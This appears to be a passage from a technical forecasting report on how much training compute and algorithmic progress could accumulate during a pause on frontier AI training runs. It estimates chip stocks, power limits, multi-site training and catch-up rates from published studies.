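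The forecast that the largest run will reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 can't be checked yet. From an estimated 2×10^27 FLOP at the beginning of 2027, the largest run would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year. That is slower than the recent trend, so the forecast remains plausible if there is no pause.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past growth in the largest systems to project that the largest in June 2026 would have 500,000 H100e and need 600 MW, including cooling. Both projections were too low. Meta's Prometheus already had about 760,000 H100e in late May, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in June, or about 1.3 GW with cooling. The paper counts H100e at 16-bit speed, but that makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips.

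The plans for 2028 are closer to the paper's projection of 3 million H100e and 2 GW. Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100e, and Fairwater Wisconsin should need about 2.7 GW with cooling. The paper's figure for 2030 is 9 GW at a single site, more than three times the power of any site on Epoch AI's list. According to the paper, that much power would be hard to secure in one location, and developers may spread runs across several sites instead.

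Both forecasts were too low in the short run, when companies could move money and equipment quickly. The years when power plants and grid connections matter most are still ahead, so the faster early growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steep through 2031.

### What a pause would change

A one-year pause would hardly affect the supply of buildings and power. The sites due in 2027 and most of those due in 2028 are under construction, and owners who have poured the concrete and signed power contracts will usually finish.

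The chips are less certain because they make up about 60% of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity and arrive last, so an owner who loses confidence can finish a building and leave part of it empty. Such sites would hold little compute during the pause, but anyone who bought chips afterward could install them sooner. An estimate based only on installed chips would miss this.

Companies would build sites that open in the third year or later only if, during the pause, they expected inference to bring in enough money to justify the investment. Companies with large advertising, retail or software businesses could keep building for longer than those that mostly rent compute to AI developers. When Epoch AI published its comparison, Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028 if trends continued.

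A pause might also make power less scarce. If chip orders slowed for two years while utilities finished plants they had already begun, supply could catch up with demand. Data centers outlast their chips, so a building that opened in 2026 could provide almost four times as much compute in 2031 on the same power if its owner replaced all the chips.

The design of the buildings would change too. All the chips in a training run must repeatedly combine their results, so they all need to be on a fast network. During inference, a small group of chips can serve users without exchanging data with the rest. A company that expected to do only inference for years could save money by connecting chips just within small groups. Epoch AI notes that even today, the buildings on one campus may or may not be networked together.

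Such a site would count fully toward the compute stock, S, and its power needs, but it couldn't run one large training job until its owner added the missing network. It would therefore lower a, the share of the stock that one run can use.

### The fastest path with a power limit

A power limit needs an assumption about how quickly power capacity can grow. In the first year, the fastest path requires 42 GW of net new capacity. Chipmakers were already selling about 9 million H100e a quarter in late 2026. At 1.1 kW each, a year of sales at that rate needs about 40 GW, so the first year needs no adjustment. For later years, a reasonable central assumption is that capacity keeps growing by 45 GW a year. That gives 135 GW at the end of 2028, almost exactly what Bloom Energy's forecast implies.

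New chips can use the added capacity and the capacity freed by retired chips. Chips using 74 of the first year's 90 GW are still running in the second year, so a limit of 135 GW leaves 61 GW for new ones. At 0.65 kW each, that is 94 million H100e. The stock becomes 93 × 0.82 + 94 = 170 million H100e, instead of 226 million without the limit.

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
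| Power limit | 90 GW | 180 GW | 270 GW |
| Fastest path, no power limit | 93 million H100e (2.3×) | 560 million (14×) | 3,490 million (87×) |
| **Fastest path, power-limited** | **93 million H100e (2.3×)** | **280 million (7×)** | **640 million (16×)** |
| Range | | 200–320 million (5–8×) | 400–1,200 million (10–30×) |

The low end of the range assumes that capacity grows by only half as much each year after the first. The high end assumes that capacity grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate implied by the planned record sites, and would reach 456 GW after five years. Efficiency matters almost as much as construction. If chip efficiency improves 40% a year instead of 30%, the central five-year figure rises from 640 million to about 860 million H100e.

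The power-limited path costs about $1.2 trillion in the first year and $1.8 trillion in the fifth. That is a lot for an industry that can't train new frontier models, but the fifth-year cost is about a tenth of the unlimited path's. The power limit is also a little tighter than the limit from processor supply, which allowed 317 million H100e after three years and 939 million after five. The paths with flat spending or flat additions need much less power than the limit allows, so their results depend on demand for chips and hardly at all on the grid.

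## Convert a stock of chips into the largest feasible training run

Nobody would put the world's whole stock of chips into one training run. For the chips that one actor does use, the formula from the first section becomes:

FLOP = chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Take one million H100e, a 100-day run and 35% utilization. The answer depends on which speed goes into the formula.

| | At 8-bit speed | At 16-bit speed |
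|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Speed per chip | 2×10^15 FLOP per second | 1×10^15 FLOP per second |
| Utilization | 35% | 35% |
| Time | 8.64×10^6 seconds | 8.64×10^6 seconds |
| **Size of the run** | **6×10^27 FLOP** | **3×10^27 FLOP** |

An H100e is a measure of 8-bit speed. An H100 does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which developers trained most earlier models. (Technical papers can add another factor of two by counting multiply-accumulates, each of which is a multiplication plus an addition and so equals two FLOP.)

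Every utilization figure is also relative to a number format, which people often leave out. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis inferred from leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts that run's utilization at about 34% of the A100's 16-bit speed, which is only 17% of its 8-bit speed. Those 25,000 chips equal about 8,000 H100e, and multiplying 8,000 H100e by the H100's 8-bit speed and 34% would overstate the run's compute by a factor of two.

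This may explain why the formula gave twice the published size for Grok 4 in the section on starting values. If xAI trained in 16-bit numbers, the format alone would account for the gap.

Counting chips at their 8-bit speed when they train in 16-bit doesn't change an overhang ratio if both runs are estimated that way. It doubles the ratio if the earlier run is a published FLOP count and the later one is estimated from H100e at 8-bit speed. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training during the pause would get up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips, and that gain should be counted as higher utilization. The calculations here keep the 8-bit speed and 30% utilization used to estimate the starting run.

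### How much of its fleet a developer would use

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The formula gives a similar figure of 193,000 H100e for 100 days at 30% utilization. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year, so the run would have taken about half of them for three months, allowing for a less favorable setup. Josh You said that this "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments.

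Epoch AI estimates that renting an H100e in 2024 effectively cost about $1.95 an hour. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the start of 2027, as Epoch AI's forecast implies, a training run using a quarter of them for 100 days would take 4.2 billion chip-hours, worth about $8 billion at that price. At the higher rents that Nvidia reported in late 2026, the run could cost twice as much.

Taking chips from customers costs more than the rent, because the developer also loses the sales. Epoch AI's calculations for Anthropic consider gross margins of 40% to 80%, which means each dollar spent on computing brings in $1.70 to $5 of revenue. If all the chips in the example came from paying customers, the lost sales would be $14 billion to $41 billion. A developer would therefore use its research chips first. If research uses half the fleet, a training run that needs a quarter of the fleet would take half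 the research chips and none from customers.

OpenAI's 7 million H100e would be about 17% of the world's stock, so a quarter of its fleet would be about 4% and half would be about 9%. The largest single site also holds about 4%, according to the previous section. A sensible central estimate for the share of the world's stock used in the first run after a pause is therefore 4%, with a range of 2% to 9%. Using OpenAI's whole fleet would mean closing ChatGPT for months, which probably only a government could order.

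The size of the largest feasible run also depends on who controls the chips. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft may also run OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may be unable to reassign those. Google has more freedom to reassign chips. Epoch AI's count for Google DeepMind excludes the chips used to recommend advertisements and those Google rents to other companies, and Google could reassign the advertising chips at any time.

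### How long the run should last

A longer run gets more FLOP from the same chips, but it commits the developer to the methods and hardware available when the run began. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs stop being worthwhile at about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model must be ready on a certain date, and that a fixed budget buys more effective compute every year, at a continuous rate g. A run of length T has to start T before the deadline, so it collects compute in proportion to:

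T × e^(−gT)

Extra time raises the first factor and lowers the second, and their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year, and 1/g is about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

Other growth rates give very different lengths.

| Algorithms improve each year | Hardware improves each year | Best length |
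|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.35× | 8.6 months |
| 2× | 1.3× | 12.6 months |
| Not at all | 1.35× | 40 months |
| 6× | 1.35× | 5.7 months |

The best length for a run depends on how fast developers expect algorithms to improve after it begins, so slower research during a pause doesn't by itself make very long runs worthwhile. If developers can test years of untried ideas once the pause ends, algorithms may improve faster than usual for a while, and the last row fits better than the second. Developers would also be racing each other, which favors short runs.

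A run that starts on the first day after the pause and ends within 8.6 months produces a better model than any run that starts later and ends on the same day. If it lasts longer, a rival that waited a few months could finish on the same day with a better model. Effective compute changes fairly slowly with run length near this 8.6-month optimum. For a given deadline, a 100-day run gets 71% of the effective compute of the best run, and a 150-day run gets 88%.

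Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 in Epoch AI's sample of 38 frontier models. On that trend it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. A pause that starts in January 2027 therefore preserves any remaining room for longer runs, which is a factor of 2.6 if the last run took 100 days. A central run length of 150 days seems reasonable, with a range of 100 to 260. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes two to nine months.

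### Failures and mixed chips

Epoch AI has seen utilization between 17% and 55% in past training runs. Utilization may be lower in much bigger runs, because chips in ordinary training work in sync and one broken chip stops the rest.

Douillard and colleagues at Google (2026) simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they call aggressive. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. When something fails, an "elastic" run drops the broken part, briefly reorganizes, and continues on the remaining chips. In the last column, 16 groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and merge the copies as they go, so a failure stops only one group.

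| Chips | Time between failures | Everything stops | Elastic | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 86% |

Failures depend on the number of physical chips, so a run that uses fewer, faster chips fails less often. Four percent of today's stock is 1.6 million H100e, or about 630,000 of Nvidia's B300s. If a developer got 30% utilization from 150,000 chips with elastic training, the same method would give about 24% at 600,000, and splitting the cluster into groups would recover the loss. In the Google team's tests, the method matched ordinary training on model quality, but the tests used simulated failures on far fewer real chips and covered only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

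After several years of purchases, a developer's fleet would also mix several generations of chips, and a synchronized run goes only as fast as its slowest chips. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on groups of two kinds of Google TPU. The groups' speeds differed by 18%, plus a further 10% that the team added on purpose. Waiting for every group kept the chips busy only 84% of the time. Merging whatever updates had arrived kept them busy all the time but made the model much worse, especially on images. Waiting briefly for the late groups also kept the chips busy all the time, and the model was about as good as with full synchronization. After a pause, the speed gaps between individual chips would be far larger, since new chips have been getting about 1.6 times faster each year, but the developer can make up for this by putting more chips in the slower groups.

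### The limits that data movement sets

Chips in a training run also spend time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled this in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. They found that utilization in a three-month run on H100-era equipment starts to fall significantly beyond about 10^28 FLOP, and that such a run is impossible at any utilization beyond about 10^31 FLOP.

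Moving data can limit training speed even within a single chip. An H100 can do 2×10^15 FLOP per second, but its main memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do about 300 multiply-accumulates for each byte it moves, which requires multiplying matrices of about 900 by 900 numbers. Spreading the same work over more chips gives each one a smaller piece, so it moves more data for each calculation, and the links between servers are slower than the chip's memory.

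A bigger run usually trains a bigger model, which gives the chips bigger pieces of work. But some of the extra work has to happen in sequence, because a model processes its input layer by layer and each training update, based on a batch of text, depends on the one before. Developers can enlarge the batch so that more chips work in parallel, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra text hardly improves the update. If batches grow more slowly than the training data, the run needs more updates and has less time for each.

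Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the practical threshold where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, this happens at a training run of 2×10^28 FLOP, or 7×10^28 for models that use only some of their parameters on each token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Past the threshold, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Using ten times as many chips as at the threshold would still give a run about five times as large.

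The hard ceiling comes from latency, the minimum delay before a calculation or message can finish. With their typical values of 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, it works out as follows:

1. Each update takes at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence, two per layer going forward and two going back. At 9 microseconds each, that is 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such updates, which cover 8.6×10^15 tokens.
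3. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the model has 4.3×10^14 parameters.
4. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, so the run comes to 2×10^31 FLOP.

Adding chips doesn't help, because the delays remain. Larger batches raise the ceiling in proportion to the square of the batch size. The lower threshold, above which utilization suffers, rises about as fast with batch size and also grows with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could reach about 2×10^29 FLOP before crossing it. Linking all the chips with the fast connections that Nvidia uses inside a server would raise the three-month threshold to 4×10^29 FLOP, and cutting every delay tenfold as well would raise it to 5×10^31 FLOP.

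The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption about batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the critical batch grows with the sixth root of the run's FLOP. Bi et al. (2024), at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, found growth closer to the cube root, which raises the threshold to 3×10^33. Newer evidence falls between the two. Epoch AI bases its own design on work in which the critical batch grows with the square root of the amount of data, or the fourth root of FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 model also used batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the 4 million used for the model in Bi et al. By the square rule, a 16-fold larger batch raises the limits about 250-fold.

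The threshold of 2×10^28 FLOP is therefore probably too low for a run in 2028 or later, and capping the overhang there would be a mistake, though the threshold is still useful for a pessimistic case. A run on four times the number of chips at the threshold would lose about a third of its utilization, dropping from 30% to 20%. The ceiling near 10^31 FLOP matters little because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note, even a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

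### Training across several sites

A developer that can link its sites can use a larger share of the world's chips in one training run than its largest campus holds. Two campuses can each hold a copy of the model, process half of every batch, and exchange results before each update.

Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a run of 5×10^28 FLOP on 3.7 million chips, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States that draw 10 gigawatts in total. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects the sites. To finish in 100 days with a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run must complete an update about every 4.8 seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the ring. Sending the results for a model of 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds if neighboring sites share a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange lengthens the run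 by at most 5%.

Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Getting permits for fiber across many states is harder than raising the money, and a developer that waited until the pause ended to apply would lose a lot of time. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they can't find enough power in one place.

Developers had already done some of this by 2026. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* and other technical papers describe training across data centers as increasingly common.

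- **Between sites with fast private links.** Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini across several data centers, *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across many sites. Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its two Fairwater campuses as a network of sites supporting one job.
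- **Over ordinary connections.** Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the capacity in Epoch AI's design. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, came from computers on three continents. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) joined three supercomputers, Frontier, LUMI and Snellius, but training at one site still gave a better model in less time.

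The slow-link methods save traffic by letting each site train alone for many updates before it merges its copy with the others. They also limit the model's size to what the site with the least memory can hold, because each site normally has to store the whole model (*FoMoE*, 2026).

A company with fast fiber between its own campuses can probably pool their chips, although developers don't publish how much utilization they lose. A company that rents chips from a dozen clouds probably can't, at least for pretraining a frontier model. Volunteer projects that train over the internet are further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that they are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

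### Reinforcement learning brings in other chips

Much of a modern training run no longer needs fast links between chips. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at a task are running inference. They need only a recent copy of the model and can work independently of each other.

*TensorHub* (2026) tested a setup with the trainers in one data center and inference-optimized chips in another. When each inference chip fetched the updated model separately, it waited 7.8 seconds for every update. When one copy crossed the link and the other chips fetched the model from that copy, only the first pair of chips waited, for 2.5 seconds. In *AuroraRL* (2026), spreading the inference chips for a small model from one region to four, on three continents, cut throughput by only 13.7%, because the system sent only the parameters that had changed.

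Suppose a developer has one million H100e on a training campus and three million elsewhere that serve customers and lack fast links. If the whole run were pretraining, it could use only the million on the campus. If three-quarters of the FLOP went into generating attempts, the run could use all four million and be up to four times as large. The real gain would be smaller, because chips that generate text usually run further below their peak speed.

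There is no public figure for how a 2026 frontier model's training compute divides between pretraining and post-training. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. If that means post-training uses half the FLOP, inference chips could roughly double the size of the run.

Sites built for inference during the pause, with networks too weak for pretraining, therefore still count in part toward the estimate, as do older chips. Chips that can run only approved models, as in the hardwired pause, mostly don't count, because the model in training changes with every update. The estimate also has to include the FLOP spent on attempts at both dates, or it will compare a pretraining run with a complete one.

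### How long it takes to start

The largest feasible run can't begin on the morning after a pause ends. The wait depends mostly on where the chips are.

| Where the chips are on the last day | What the developer has to do | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|
| On a training campus, serving customers or running experiments | Move the work elsewhere and load the training software | Weeks |
| On a site with an inference network | Add faster links between the buildings or racks | 2–5 months |
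| In a warehouse, with an empty building ready | Install racks, wiring and network | About 5 months |
| Not yet bought, with no building | Build the site | Up to 2 years |

The last two rows are based on construction times in Epoch AI's data, and the first two are guesses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) supports a short wait for the first row, at least on sites like Fairwater, where a dedicated network lets the company reassign chips between pretraining, reinforcement learning and other work.

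Developers also have to test the training recipe. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast cited by Transformer that experiments are essential before a long pretraining run, because a mistake in the algorithm wastes months of computing. If the pause had a cap just below the old frontier, developers could have done much of that testing before it ended. If the cap was very low, a careful developer would first train at perhaps a tenth of the full size, which could add a month or two.

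A plausible central estimate for preparation is three months. The range runs from a few weeks, for a developer that knew the end date and prepared in advance, to six months. With three months of preparation, a 150-day run would finish about eight months after the pause ends, before any final safety tests. A stock growing 2.5-fold a year would grow by another 26% in those three months, so the formula should use the stock on the day the run starts.

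The developer could also begin with fewer chips and add more later. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a small model by letting spare chips join for part of the run while keeping the total FLOP fixed. With up to four times as many chips, the run took 62% of its original time, compared with 80% for ordinary training.

### Values for the first run after a pause

| Term | Last run before the pause | First run after it | Range |
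|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's stock | 1% | 4% | 2–9% |
| Run length | 100 days | 150 days | 100–260 days |
| Utilization, against 8-bit speed | 30% | 30% | 20–35% |
| **All three, relative to the last run** | **1** | **6** | **1.3–27** |

The extremes of the last row occur only if the errors in every term push the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is about 2.5 to 16.

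The factor of 6 does not include any new chips. On the day the pause begins, a developer with 4% of the stock could start a run of about 1.2×10^28 FLOP, six times the size of the largest so far, if it were willing to give up its experiments. Growth in the stock then multiplies that figure.

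## Add algorithmic progress and test how quickly developers catch up

The last term in the effective overhang ratio is A, the gain from better algorithms between the last run before the pause and the first one after it. Published estimates of the gain in an ordinary year range from about twofold to 60-fold. Compounded over five years, those two rates differ by a factor of 24 million, so the choice between them matters more than anything in the chip projections.

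### How researchers measure the gain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same result, such as a test score, at two dates. If a score took 10^25 FLOP one year and 2.5×10^24 the next, the gain is fourfold. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress". For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores.

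The most direct way to estimate the rate of catch-up is to track how the least training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Aaron Scher did this in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and 57-fold a year in his weighted average.

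Trend lines like these are fitted to very few models. Scher found that the compute needed to reach one score level fell 30,000-fold a year, but only twofold a year at the next level up. The steeper trend starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a model in the same group that had needed far less compute. A week is too short for new discoveries to explain that difference. Scher's own forecast, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

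The alternative is to estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from extra compute and attribute the rest to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They estimated the effect of extra compute by comparing models within families that share a training recipe but differ in size. Their main estimate of software progress is sixfold a year, but it ranges from twofold to 50-fold depending on the family, and Scher points out that the families contain only 12 models in total, all versions of Meta's Llama.

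Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, similarly estimated algorithmic progress by removing compute's contribution from the growth in time horizons. A model's time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that horizons rise with roughly the 0.45 power of compute, so compute alone would have had to grow almost 14-fold a year to explain the trend. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 a year for algorithms. Their own estimate is 3.5.

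| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 27× | 243× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | 43× | 530× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | 216× | 7,800× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 1,000× | 100,000× |
| Scher, median | 16× | mostly 10–100× | 4,100× | 1 million× |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | mostly 10–100× | 185,000× | 600 million× |

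Most people cite the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. Two overviews from 2026 give ranges of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* gives 3- to 60-fold.

One check on the long-run figures is how much hardware it would take, five years later, to match the largest run of 2026, which used about 2×10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take about 1,600 H100s running for 100 days. At tenfold a year, it would take four H100s for the same 100 days, and at 57-fold, one H100 for an hour and a half. The last result isn't credible and the tenfold one is hard to believe, which suggests that the fast estimates describe rates that can't continue for five years.

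### Copying a result is easier than passing it

Scher specifies that he measured catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to repeat a result that somebody has already achieved. These developers know that the result is possible and can often learn from the model that got there first, for example through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute. Distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, because there is no better model to imitate.

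The first training run after a pause is meant to surpass the old frontier. Catch-up rates are therefore good evidence of how many developers could match that frontier during the pause, but much weaker evidence about A.

Other biases also push the catch-up estimates up. A commenter on Scher's post noted that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that models trained to reason at length replace some training compute with more compute per answer. The commenter still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. Both made testable forecasts. In September 2025, the lowest-compute model to score 65 on the index had used 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that this figure would fall 20-fold within a year, to 1.9×10^23, and the commenter predicted a 13-fold fall, to 3×10^23. They therefore disagree less about catch-up than the comment thread suggests.

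### Some of the gain came from scale

Even the slower estimates may be too high for a pause. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and removed one innovation at a time, such as a newer optimizer or a better way to encode word order. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

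Gundlach and colleagues found bigger gains when they trained larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. They credit 88% of it (counted in logarithms) to two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

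This matters for A because the overhang ratio compares two runs that would both use modern Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Only methods that researchers find during the pause count toward A. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers have been finding new methods more slowly than the headline rates imply.

Their largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, though, and their conclusions concern runs 100,000 times as large. They also relied on other studies for the effect of better data and left out post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since companies now spend billions of dollars on it and capabilities rose in the past year without much growth in training compute. It converts the results of Gundlach and colleagues into a gain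 of about 2.2-fold a year.

Threefold a year is a reasonable central rate of algorithmic progress for frontier runs in normal times, with a low value of twofold and a high value of sixfold. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold includes post-training, where early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks. Another discovery like that is possible during a pause, but it would be odd to assume one every year.

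### How much research needs compute

During a pause on large training runs, researchers can still come up with ideas but may not be able to find out which ones work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small-scale tests can also miss useful ideas, such as reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

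Whitfill and colleagues built a model on the assumption that experiments are the bottleneck. In their equation, the speed of progress depends on A itself, because ideas may get harder to find, and on E, the compute available for experiments:

Speed of progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times that rate. Since training compute and experiment compute have grown together, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

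They tested one part of the model, the link between compute and time horizons, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The link held fairly well across four orders of magnitude of compute. That supports the way they convert compute into capability, but it doesn't test their assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

Adding researchers to the model barely changed the result, and halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45%. The model puts about two-thirds of the weight on labor, following an earlier estimate for OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill. But OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, so most of the growth in research input still comes from compute. By a rough calculation from these figures, with experiment compute growing fourfold a year, compute accounts for about 60% of algorithmic progress and staff for 40%.

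The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, gives a similar split. It assumes that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by 2.5, while a hundred times as much coding labor only about doubles it. One of its developers calculated that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute. He then ran the model with training and experiment compute held constant from the start of 2027. This delayed the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, from 2030 to 2039, so progress that would have taken three years took twelve.

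Slower research causes only part of that delay, and the loss of larger training runs causes the rest. The developer estimated that software progress averaged about half its normal speed over the twelve years. The slowdown builds gradually, because researchers keep the chips they have and lose only the additional ones they would have received. When he stopped compute growth in 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. Software progress would therefore run at somewhat more than half speed during a three-year pause starting in January 2027.

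The strongest evidence against a tight link between algorithmic progress and compute is the recent progress from better data, which may need people more than chips. AI systems could also do much of the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI without more hardware, won't happen. An Epoch AI author gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. If that happened during a pause, overhang ratios would be of little use, because developers could go far past the old frontier without any large training run.

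The cap on training may also free compute for experiments, since a developer that can't start a run on 390,000 H100e still has the chips. AI Impacts doubts that this helps much. It guesses that work on scaling and work on algorithms don't really trade off, and it notes that some algorithmic improvements only become worthwhile at larger scale. But its post dates from 2023, and OpenAI now uses far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so the extra chips would be useful, though not a big share of the total.

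### Back to the trend, or onward at the old pace?

Zach Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, a developer that resumes jumps back onto an underlying curve of progress. In the other, progress picks up where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

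He suggests choosing between them by imagining that somebody had trained a model as large as GPT-4 in 2018. If it would have been almost as good as the real GPT-4, compute matters most, and developers can catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, they need the years of research in between. The same comparison can be made between a 10^28 FLOP run today and one a few years from now.

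Developers also learn from each run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. The pause also interrupts feedback loops in which better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce useful data. Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up is even less realistic than it first appears.

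He treats these loops as one of several reasons for doubt, but their importance depends heavily on the design of the pause. Revenue and user data would keep coming in if a cap didn't restrict inference. Under a hardwired pause or a rule that sends all compute to customers, researchers would have little to do, and many would leave.

### Evidence from other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, for cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend and rapid growth then returned the technology to that trend. His short answer to the title's question is no.

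The closest match was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. During that time engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, which were later used in cars. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicle. The faster progress lasted about two years and was followed by another pause, with the record still slightly below its old trend line.

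Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then jumped, but for technical reasons. The next cable design needed three changes at once, and accelerators went through similar cycles as old designs reached their limits. Alcohol production in the United States was a natural candidate because Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in price.

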